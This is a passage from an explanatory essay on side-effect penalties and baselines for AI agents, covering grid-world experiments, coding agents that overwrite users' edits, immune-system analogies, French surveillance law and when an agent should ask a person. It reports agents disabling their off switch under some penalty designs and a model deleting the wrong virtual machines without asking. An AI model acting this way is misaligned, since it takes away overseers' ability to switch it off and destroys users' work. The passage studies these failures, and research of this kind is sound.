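The agent also needs a measure of distance, d. Krakovna and colleagues build theirs from *reachability*, which is how easily the agent could get from one state to another. If the quickest route from x to y takes N steps, then

R(x; y) = γᴺ,

where γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99. A state ten steps away then has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. (If chance plays a part, R is an average.) Setting γ to 1 ignores the number of steps and asks only whether the agent can get there.

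The simplest measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), which is high when the agent can no longer get back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline, and averages the losses:

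d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. Suppose a robot can stand on any of ten squares in a room with two vases, which it can break but not mend or move. There are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states, and with γ = 1 the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts 20 states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts 30 out of reach, and the penalty rises to 0.75, whereas unreachability would be 1 in either case.

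The penalty added by each broken vase shrinks quickly, though. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine would together add slightly less than that. The owner would be unlikely to judge the damage this way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would require someone to specify those states.

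They also test *attainable utility*, a related measure by Turner and others. It replaces the states with a list of possible goals and averages the change in how well the agent could pursue each one.

### Taking a diner's food away

To test the baselines, Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds. One is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can walk there without touching the belt or take an equally long route that knocks the dish off. The researchers scaled the results so that 1 meant leaving the dish alone and 0 meant knocking it off.

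An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to touch the dish and usually didn't. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, because the penalty, which was intended to make them more careful, led them to take away somebody's food.

The agents took the dish off the belt because eating it is irreversible. At the start, the agent could reach many arrangements of the room that include the dish. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can reach none of them and is penalized for the loss as if it had caused it. Taking the dish off the belt keeps many of them within reach. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *interference* for cases like this, where an agent prevents or undoes a change made by other people or by nature in order to stay near its baseline.

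Unreachability did not cause interference here, but only because it is a crude measure. The agent could never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always 1 and couldn't affect its choices. In another world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good. Both pushes made the starting state unreachable, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility prevented this.

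In this version of the restaurant, the sushi agent was choosing between two equally short routes, so even a tiny penalty would determine its choice. In a later version, which Krakovna and colleagues describe in a paper discussed below, interfering meant a longer walk, and an agent rewarded for keeping its options open still took the food.

The agents left the dish alone with either inaction baseline. The person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing, so the empty plate was not a deviation.

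### Putting a rescued vase back on the belt

The inaction baseline also has a problem. In another of these worlds, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without a penalty, the agent took the vase off and then left it alone, scoring 0.98.

The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline is a broken vase, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty after the rescue because the vase is intact. Several of the agents with this baseline took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and put it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. On the walkway, an agent that had stopped a theft could reduce its penalty by leaving the bicycle unlocked for the thief.

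Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoided offsetting when it counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was not penalized. Every version that also counted gains as deviations led to offsetting.

Counting only losses creates a different problem when someone switches the agent off, which people are surely entitled to do. In a further test, the agent could disable its off switch and carry on to its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses, but not under the versions that also counted gains. This is probably because an agent that stays on has more options than one that has been switched off, and a penalty that counts only losses doesn't penalize extra options.

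The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, and the resulting state then becomes the new point of comparison. All the agents with this baseline left the rescued vase alone.

But a comparison made one step later misses effects that take longer to appear. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. To catch such effects, the researchers have the agent simulate what would happen if it did nothing more, once from the present state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

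Even that isn't enough, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop. When it opens the front door, a simulation shows that the wind will blow in and knock over a vase, so the agent receives a penalty immediately. It could still save the vase by closing the door behind it, but this wouldn't cancel the penalty. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The original inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the vase would be whole if the agent had never gone out.

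An agent should therefore undo some of its own effects and keep others. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests separating effects that were the purpose of the task from those that were only a means to it. The agent should close the door, which it opened only to do the task, but leave the vase on the belt intact, because protecting it was the task. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. An agent would need to know what its task was for, and the paper proposes a map of causes and effects to supply that knowledge.

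### Rewarding what people might want to do next

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a different reason why side effects matter, which is that someone may want to use the same place again. If the agent breaks a vase, it can't put flowers in the vase when someone later asks. So the researchers reward the agent for how well it could carry out a randomly chosen future task in the world it leaves behind. In their experiments, each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely.

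On its own, this reward gives an agent a strong reason to interfere. Some future tasks involve the sushi, and nobody can carry them out once the diner has eaten it. The researchers therefore imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline, the world as it would be if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent earns credit for a future task only when both of them could have finished it. In a world without chance, the credit is

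γ^max(n, n′),

where n is the number of steps the task would take from the present state and n′ is the number it would take from the baseline. If the present state makes a task quicker than the baseline does, the agent gains nothing extra. If the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, n′ is infinite and the credit is zero whether or not the agent saves the dish.

The table gives the average number of bad outcomes per episode. The last column is for a game in which the agent collects two coins and may push boxes into positions it can't get them out of.

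| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box ruined | Boxes ruined in coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results are clear, but they come from very small environments. The exact method ran out of memory when the coin game had three coins. A neural network approximation could handle that game, but it ruined about one box per episode. In the restaurant, the approximation took the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

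Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in worlds without chance, an agent that has no task and only this reward can't do better than follow the baseline policy. If that policy is to do nothing, the agent has no incentive to interfere, as they intended, but it also has no incentive to restore anything. The baseline doesn't specify what needs restoring, so if the university wants the bin picked up, it has to ask for that as a task. The baseline can then limit what else the agent disturbs along the way.

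### When doing nothing is a poor standard

All of this assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning and a tolerable result. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. A stepwise baseline would then compare the agent's actions with the crash, and Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that, oddly, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An agent that runs the university's gate has a milder version of this problem, because somebody has to decide whether inaction means leaving the gate open or leaving it shut.

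In a world that is very sensitive to small disturbances, every action changes a great deal. If the agent opens the gate ten seconds late, different people meet on the path and the rest of the day goes differently. An agent that could predict all this would see that any action takes it far from the baseline. With a high β it would do nothing, and with a low β it would have little protection against causing serious harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that there may be no easy setting in between, and that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. They mention an earlier suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of exact histories, but no one had turned it into a working method when they wrote.

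Their other main objection is that a distance measure penalizes good and bad changes alike. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from using it. A measure based on values could separate good changes from bad ones, but the designer would have to specify those values, which is the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

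### What the state of a place says about its users

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and others proposed that an agent could infer people's values from the state of the world. As Lindner and colleagues explain, the method assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and uses this to learn which parts they care about.

Suppose a flower bed lies on the shortest way across a lawn. If people didn't care about the flowers, each person who crossed might have a 1% chance of trampling them. After 500 people, the chance of finding the bed intact would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If people did care and walked round it, we would expect the bed to be intact. An agent that finds the flowers untouched therefore has good evidence that people want them left alone, although nobody has said so.

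The flowers' survival is better evidence of what people want than a learned normal is, because the flowers would not have survived unless people had made an effort. Nobody had to make an effort to keep wheelchairs out of the university's footage, so their absence is not evidence of what anyone wants.

But the inference fails when the state doesn't result from people's choices, or when it results from choices they would no longer make. If an agent starts work the morning after a storm, the fallen branches aren't evidence that people want them there. A flight of steps may lack a ramp only because nobody who controlled the budget used a wheelchair. A crack in the paving may remain because repairs are expensive, so the agent would have to know what a repair costs before inferring that people don't mind the crack. And if the university decided yesterday to replace the flower bed with bicycle racks,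 the intact flowers are evidence only of what people wanted before that decision.

The method also uses the starting state as its standard, so Krakovna and colleagues expected it to make the agent interfere in places that change without the agent, though they did not test this. Their later paper adds that someone has to tell the agent which features of the world to consider. If the list includes flowers but not footpaths, the agent can't learn that anyone cares about footpaths.

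### When a person edits the files an agent is working on

Until recently, agents that undid people's changes existed mainly in grid worlds. Coding agents, which write and repair software, now share a workspace with people who are entitled to change it. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed a published collection of real coding sessions and found that the user had changed files in 59% of them.

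Programmers usually keep their files in Git, which stores a project's history as a series of saved versions. The command `git reset --hard` in effect restores a starting state. It returns the files that Git tracks to a saved version and discards every unsaved change to them, whoever made it. `git clean -xfd` is close to a removal objective, because it deletes everything in the folder that Git has no record of. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives both as examples of dangerous operations that a simple request such as "reset the branch" or "clean the folder" can involve.

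OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. To counter this, it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

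OpenAI built a test to measure the effect, and later a harder one in which the agent has to undo its own work after a long session without touching the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reverted perfectly (harder test) | Preserved the user's work (harder test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
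| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The training with a simulated user appears to have worked on its intended problem, although thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, points out that a score of 88% still leaves 12%. On the harder test, the same model did worse than its predecessor and preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. A model can evidently learn not to revert edits during ordinary work without learning whose edits are whose, which it needs to know when someone asks it to revert something. OpenAI similarly says a safe agent should distinguish its own work from the user's and protect the user's changes by default, and it trained later models to do so.

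Progress after that was uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports avoidance scores of 0.83 for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Earlier models had received extra instructions to be cautious, and OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Sol and GPT-5.5 each finished the task without overwriting anything 44% of the time. The tests insert conflicting changes on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often users lose work.

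In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a clearer improvement. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many warnings for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Those warnings cover much more than lost edits, and OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable everywhere.

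### Are these agents restoring a normal state?

The reverted edits only partly fit the pattern. A coding agent expects its workspace to contain the files as it last read them, plus the changes it has made since. A user's edit departs from that expectation, and reverting the edit removes the difference. But the expectation is not a learned normal in the sense of a distribution estimated from many examples. Nobody gave the models a restoration objective, and unlike the surprise-minimising agents, they were not rewarded for familiar surroundings.

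OpenAI reports the tendency without explaining it, and several explanations seem possible. The agent may take the unexpected change for a fault or its own mistake. It may find that a test now fails and restore the last working version as the quickest repair. Or it may rewrite the whole file from an old copy, erasing the user's edit without noticing it. Only the first explanation involves undoing the edit *because* it is unexpected.

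Other losses have different causes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI blames overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A perfect record of who had changed what might not have prevented this, because the agent was too eager to finish.

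The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes a handful of cases in which the model accidentally wiped the user's home folder while trying to change the setting that tells programs where that folder is. The cause was a technical error that had nothing to do with the folder's earlier state.

### When the user's edit is wrong

In OpenAI's test, the agent is supposed to protect the user's edits, whereas SWE-Touch tests what an agent does when the user's edit is a mistake. Tan and colleagues gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs to fix. For nearly every task, a separate program wrote a small edit, about seven lines long on average, that looked plausible but interfered with the fix. The researchers checked that the edit didn't solve the task by itself and that a known correct fix no longer passed the tests with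 the edit in place. When the agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user made the edit and sent a message about it, up to three times.

The average share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points. The loss was small for the best models and large for some others:

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
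| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Conflicting edits by the simulated user lowered the average score for seven of the models by 7.2 points, while small helpful edits changed it by only 0.1 points. The main cause of the drop was the conflicting edit rather than the message. In separate tests of four models, a silent edit lowered every model's score, but a message without an edit made little consistent difference.

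Tan and colleagues then examined the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved before. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. So the most common failure was too much deference to the user, the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in its Codex models. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, because in 79.3% of its failures it had changed or removed the user's edit, often replacing it with something that was also wrong.

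These results can't show whether agents undo changes they should respect, because every conflicting edit was wrong by design and an agent had to override it to succeed. In a sample of runs, GPT-5.5 acted against the last edit 90% of the time. That is good behaviour in SWE-Touch, but overwriting a user's change counts as a failure in OpenAI's test. An agent that knew only that the code had changed could not do well on both tests.

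The benchmark also gives an agent no credit for asking the user about the change, as a considerate colleague might. The user owns the project and has just announced the change, so they may now want the program to do something different. But Tan and colleagues score only whether the final program passes the tests. They hope future training will produce agents that neither accept every edit nor revert edits automatically, and that ask for clarification when they need it.

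### What a baseline would have to record

Suppose a bicycle is missing from the racks, either because its owner rode it home or because a thief took it. The racks look the same in both cases, and so does any baseline the agent might compare them with. A penalty d(s; s′) depends only on these two states, so it is the same in both cases, whichever measure the engineer picks. To treat the owner and the thief differently, the agent needs to know how the present state came about.

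In particular, it needs to know who made each change and with what right. For the five changes on the walkway, the record might look like this:

| Change | Who made it | With what right | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tree | Gardeners | An order from the university | Leave it |
| Fallen bin | Nobody | Does not apply | Pick it up |
| Missing bicycle | A thief | None | Tell the owner and the police |
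| Table | Student society | Permission that ended on Thursday | Ask the society to collect it |
| Moved bench | The agent | Needed for the ambulance | Put it back |

Software teams already keep records like this. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which tests teams of coding agents that each act for a different person, every agent can read the shared code but only one may change it. Each agent can see its own user's private files but not other users', and the system records reviews and approvals. An agent that finds an unfamiliar change there can check who was allowed to make it and whether anyone approved it. Git alone helps less, because it records the author of each committed change but not who made an uncommitted one.

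Knowing whose name is on a change isn't enough to tell whether it was legitimate. A thief can use a stolen password, an employee can exceed their authority, and an agent may act under the name of the person it works for. Rights also expire, as the society's did. Later, authorised work may depend on an unauthorised change, and undoing the change would then damage that work. The agent also needs its own right to undo a change. The society has overstayed, but that doesn't entitle the agent to throw the table away. A saved copy of the earlier state would make some wrong restorations reversible, but it wouldn't show which ones were wrong.

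The agent can at least know fairly reliably what it has done itself. A rule that it may undo only its own changes would protect the gardeners, the society and the programmer who edits a file while the agent is working. The agent would also leave the bin on the ground until somebody asked it to pick the bin up, but most people would probably accept that.

The hardest cases are changes with no record. In a company's code, it may be reasonable to suspect an unapproved change, because everyone who works there needs permission to make one. On a public path, people may do most things without permission. The woman standing there with a placard has no permit because she doesn't need one. If the agent undid every change that lacked a recorded approval, it would be treating recorded approval as the new normal and would again classify her as a deviation.

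## Naming the harm, asking first and keeping removal reversible

The woman with the placard isn't hurting anyone, so an agent that acted only against harm would leave her alone. Immunologists have had a similar argument for more than thirty years about whether the body attacks things because they are foreign or because they do damage.

### Foreign or harmful?

The older answer is that the body attacks whatever is not part of itself. *Self or nonself*, a history from 2025, places the high point of this view between 1950 and the early 1980s. On this account, the body learns the difference by elimination. It produces lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, with receptors that vary largely at random. As these cells mature in the thymus and the bone marrow, those that react to the body's own molecules die. The survivors can react to almost anything else. This resembles one-class learning because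 it needs examples of the body's own molecules but not of disease.

*How tissue injury alarms the immune system* lists several everyday facts that are hard to reconcile with this account. Brushing the teeth often lets bacteria into the blood but doesn't cause sepsis. A pregnant woman does not reject her fetus, although half of its antigens (the molecules that lymphocytes recognise) come from the father. A nursing mother tolerates milk proteins that her body did not make when she was a child. In autoimmune disease, however, the body attacks tissue that was there all along.

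In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that damage triggers immune responses. *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis* describes how injured cells release danger signals, which activate the cells that present antigens to lymphocytes. Without those signals, lymphocytes become tolerant of the antigen. Cells that die in the ordinary, programmed way do not trigger a response. In a passage quoted in *Living in a Hostile World*, Matzinger describes an immune system "more concerned with entities that do damage than with those that are foreign".

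| Case | Foreign? | Damage? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria | Yes | No | Tolerance |
| Fetus | Half | No | Tolerance |
| Milk proteins | No, but new | No | Tolerance |
| Virus that kills cells | Yes | Yes | Attack |
| Crushed muscle | No | Yes | Inflammation |

Damage predicts the response in all five rows and foreignness does not, but these cases favor Matzinger's view. Transplants are harder for it to explain, because the body will reject a donated kidney that is keeping it alive. A defender can point out that surgery injures tissue, but patients usually need anti-rejection drugs long after the wound has healed.

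Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, describe both enthusiasm and criticism among immunologists, and ask whether "danger" is well defined. According to *Cognitive and Memory Functions in Plant Immunity*, biologists find it hard to predict when a response will occur because they know so little about what danger consists of at the molecular level. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* similarly objects that telling danger from its absence is the same kind of problem as telling self from nonself.

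So an engineer who replaces "foreign" with "harmful" still has to define "harmful", though harm is now the thing that matters. Timing is also a problem. Cells release danger signals only after they are injured, which a body can tolerate because it can spare a few cells. The university can't wait until someone is stabbed, so its agent would have to act on earlier signs, which are often misleading.

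### Random detectors

Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues turned the older model into a computer program in 1994, in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*. Their *negative selection algorithm* checks whether anything has changed in a file:

1. Cut the file into short strings, which count as self.
2. Generate strings at random.
3. Discard any random string that matches a string from the file. (Two strings match if they agree in enough consecutive positions.)
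4. Use the remaining strings as detectors. If one of them later matches part of the file, something has changed.

The method needs no list of known viruses, but it takes far more computation when normal is varied. Suppose a random string has a 1% chance of matching any given string, independently of the others. Then 230 detectors will catch about 90% of foreign strings, because the chance that all of them miss is 0.99²³⁰, or about 10%. A candidate detector survives step 3 with probability 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of strings in the file. If the file has 100 strings, 37% of candidates survive, so the program has to generate about 630 to get 230 detectors. If the file has 1,000 strings, about one candidate in 23,000 survives, and the program has to generate more than five million.

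A match also shows only that the file has changed. A virus and a security update would both set off the detectors.

### Slowing a program down instead of killing it

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, considered what a computer should do after an alarm. Some commercial products could already kill programs and cut connections, but these features were not widely used because the risk of doing this to a legitimate user was too high. They did not expect false alarms to disappear, because legitimate activity keeps producing new patterns and the same action can be part of an administrator's job or an intruder's attack.

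They wanted a response that would do little damage when it was wrong. Their system, pH, watches the system calls of every running program, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, for example. For each program, pH records which pairs of calls normally occur close together. A call that forms an unrecorded pair with a recent one counts as an anomaly. If n of the program's last 128 calls were anomalies, and n is at least 1, pH delays each new call by

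delay = k × 2ⁿ,

where the user sets k. In the experiments, k was 0.04 seconds, which gives these delays:

| Anomalies in the last 128 calls | Delay for each call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes |
| 18 | 2.9 hours |

A user would hardly notice the delay from one odd call, whereas a program that keeps behaving oddly more or less stops. pH can also refuse to let a suspicious program start another program. Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses on three attacks that give an intruder full control of the machine:

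| Attack | Anomalies | Delays alone | Refusing to start programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret password in the remote login program | 5 | Intruder got in, but slowly | Stopped it |
| Memory overflow in the same program | 4 | Intruder got in, but slowly | Stopped it |
| Flaw in Linux, exploited through the mail program | 47 in one process | Stopped it, with delays of at least two hours | No effect |

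Delays alone therefore stopped only the noisiest attack, and stopping the other two required an outright refusal. Somayaji and Forrest hoped that a slow connection would make some intruders give up, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

With its responses switched off, pH slowed a large programming job by about 4%. The false alarms were more of a nuisance. When Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers, it slowed a clock and a battery monitor after the user moved windows around. Delays to the program that controls the display could freeze the whole session. Somayaji and Forrest had to tell pH to accept some of this behaviour, and they warn that it could also learn to accept an attack. An attacker could also make a program behave oddly but harmlessly so that pH would slow it down.

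The university could make the walkway gate open more slowly for unusual people instead of keeping them out. The man in the chicken costume would wait a few seconds on one day. But the woman in the wheelchair would wait every day, because the delay depends on how unusual she is, not on whether she is dangerous. If the wait began at five seconds and doubled with each further unusual feature, someone who was unusual in six ways would wait 160 seconds each time.

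### France's list of events

Somayaji and Forrest note that commercial products had to reserve drastic responses for attacks they could reliably identify from a known signature. A legislature can similarly limit a camera system by naming the events it may look for.

France did this before the 2024 Paris Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to try out software that analyses surveillance video in real time. The government's rewriting of the law, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), limits the software to "predetermined events" that may present or reveal a risk of terrorism or of serious attacks on people's safety. The software reports these events, and the security services decide what to do. For the first trial, a decree of August 2023 named eight:

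- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- a crowd that is too dense
- a fire

This list doesn't cover using a wheelchair, wearing a costume or holding a placard. But most of the events are signs of possible harm rather than harm itself, and some depend on a further standard. For example, somebody has to decide which areas are sensitive. If the software learned the common direction of traffic from footage, the list would contain a learned normal.

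The official evaluation was inconclusive. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026*, a deputy critical of the technology quoted the evaluation committee's report. According to the quoted passages, performance was hard to assess and varied between uses, results for crowd movements were still uncertain, and suitable protection zones were difficult to define. In a summary, the Sénat, the upper house, judges the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system.

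The Sénat nevertheless saw reasons to extend the trial. The Paris police, two transport operators and the city of Cannes had welcomed the technology, and the committee had found that its design did not infringe civil liberties. The users' approval has some value, but it doesn't show how often the software was right.

The first trial ended on 31 March 2025. The trial had since been extended to 31 December 2027, according to an amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale by opponents of a further extension. Parliament passed the new law in July 2026, extending the trial to the end of 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

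The authorities could previously use the software only at sporting, recreational and cultural events. The law now also allows them to use it at other events, such as an international summit, and in public places that the interior minister lists as particularly exposed to the same risks.

In its article *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns against this technology, calls the successive extensions a strategy of small steps. The group says that officials interpret the risks very broadly and have found them at Taylor Swift concerts. It also objects that an authorisation will last up to three months and be renewable indefinitely. But the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted applies the three-month limit only to places at risk because of exceptional circumstances. Where the risk is permanent, the software may run for as long as the cameras are authorised.

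A list of events therefore limits what the software looks for, but not where or for how long it looks. Restrictions also need enforcing. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops use software that analyses customers' movements, although France's data protection authority and highest administrative court have declared it illegal.

### Watching for anything, acting on a few things

The main objection to any list is that it leaves out dangers its authors did not foresee, which was the reason for learning a normal. For example, if someone pours an unknown liquid across the campus walkway, the spill may not cause any of France's eight events until somebody slips.

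The university can keep a learned normal for this purpose and still restrict what the agent does with it. The agent may report anything unusual to a guard, but may shut the gate by itself only for a named harm such as a fire. When it sees the liquid, it calls the guard, who looks at the picture and closes the path. This takes the guard a few minutes, and somebody may get hurt in that time. An agent that removed every deviation would have shut the gate at once, but it would also have shut it for the wheelchair and the chicken costume. If the same danger appears again, the university can add it to the list of named harms.

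The guard will still look at some harmless people more often because they are unusual. That is a burden on them, but if the guard only looks at a screen, it is a much smaller one than exclusion.

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The Act classes many systems used in areas such as education, employment and policing as high-risk, but exempts some that pose no significant risk of harm. A system that detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions can be exempt if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks, after the fact, whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern.

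Such software may point out that a teacher's marks are unusually low this year, but it would no longer fit the exemption if it raised the marks by itself. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so software that rated students by how unusual they were would probably not qualify. The provision is narrower than it may sound, because it applies to unusual official decisions rather than unusual members of the public.

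### How sure the agent needs to be

An agent whose objective names a specific harm can still remove harmless things by mistake. Most abandoned bags, for example, are harmless. The agent therefore needs to know how probable harm must be before removal is justified. Let p be the probability of harm, given everything the agent knows. Let L_wrong be the loss from removing something harmless and L_miss the loss from leaving something harmful.

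Removal has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_wrong, and leaving the thing alone has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Removal is better only if

p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).

If a wrongful removal and a missed harm are equally bad, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure that something is harmful before removing it. If a wrongful removal is 50 times as bad, the agent needs to be more than 50/51, or about 98%, sure. These thresholds assume that removal always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, the second threshold rises to about 99%.

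In the earlier example, the detector's alarm multiplied the odds of harm by 99, which raised the probability from one in 10,000 to only about 1%. To reach the required 98%, the agent would need evidence that multiplies the original odds by about 500,000. If equally good detectors made unrelated mistakes, alarms from two of them would multiply the odds by 99 × 99, or about 9,800, and raise the probability to just under 50%. A third alarm would bring the multiplier to about 970,000, which is enough. But three detectors trained on the same footage might all flag the woman in the wheelchair for the same reason.

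When missing a harm is much worse than a wrongful removal, the same rule favours removal. If the probability of harm is about 1%, the agent should remove everything it flags when a missed harm is more than 101 times as bad as a wrongful removal. That could be true of briefly closing a gate to prevent a murder, but is unlikely to be true of arresting someone who might steal a bicycle.

A learned normal doesn't provide p or the two losses. Someone has to choose the losses, preferably with advice from the people the agent might remove.

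### Asking a person

An agent doesn't have to choose between removing something and ignoring it. The engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when a machine should decline to classify a case and pass it on. If asking a person costs L_ask and the person always answers correctly, the agent should ask when L_ask is smaller than both expected losses, which means when p lies between

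L_ask / L_miss and 1 − L_ask / L_wrong.

Suppose a missed harm costs 1,000 points, a wrongful removal 50,000 and a question 5. The agent should then ask whenever the probability of harm is between 0.5% and 99.99%. The flagged events on the walkway, at about 1%, fall inside this range. Of a million events, the detector flagged 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, which gives the following totals:

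| What the agent does with flagged events | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Removes them all | 499,950,000 |
| Ignores them all | 99,000 |
| Asks about them all | 50,490 |

Asking is the best of the three, but it loses only 48,510 fewer points than ignoring the alarms. A single wrongful removal loses more than that, so if the guard mistakenly approves even one removal among the 9,999 harmless cases, the university would have done better to switch the detector off.

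No guard is likely to be that reliable. At two minutes each, 10,098 questions would take about 337 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. A guard who has seen a hundred false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all, or may get through the queue by approving whatever the agent proposes.

Users of coding agents already face this problem. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that misused, or could have misused, their access to files. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

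The university could reduce the number of questions by having the agent ask only about the most probable harms, but the agent would then miss more of the others. The university also needs to decide what happens when nobody answers. Treating silence as approval would lead to the most unreviewed removals on the busiest nights, while treating it as refusal would leave real dangers in place until a guard was free. A short delay like those in pH can help because it leaves time to ask, but the burden falls on the person who waits.

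### Changes that wait for approval

Asking in advance is less important if someone can undo the action afterwards, but often nobody can. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where they knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

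They therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between an agent and the user's real files. It has three main features:

- *Staging* keeps the agent's changes separate. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the real files stay the same until the user approves the changes. The agent can't approve them itself.
- *Snapshots* save the state after each command and show the agent which files the command changed. The agent can then return to an earlier state.
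- *Progressive permission* makes the agent wait for the user's decision before it opens files in sensitive places. Users can turn each decision into a rule for next time.

The last feature exists because some actions leave nothing to restore. If an agent reads a password and sends it to someone, the file with the password is unchanged, but the recipient now knows the password.

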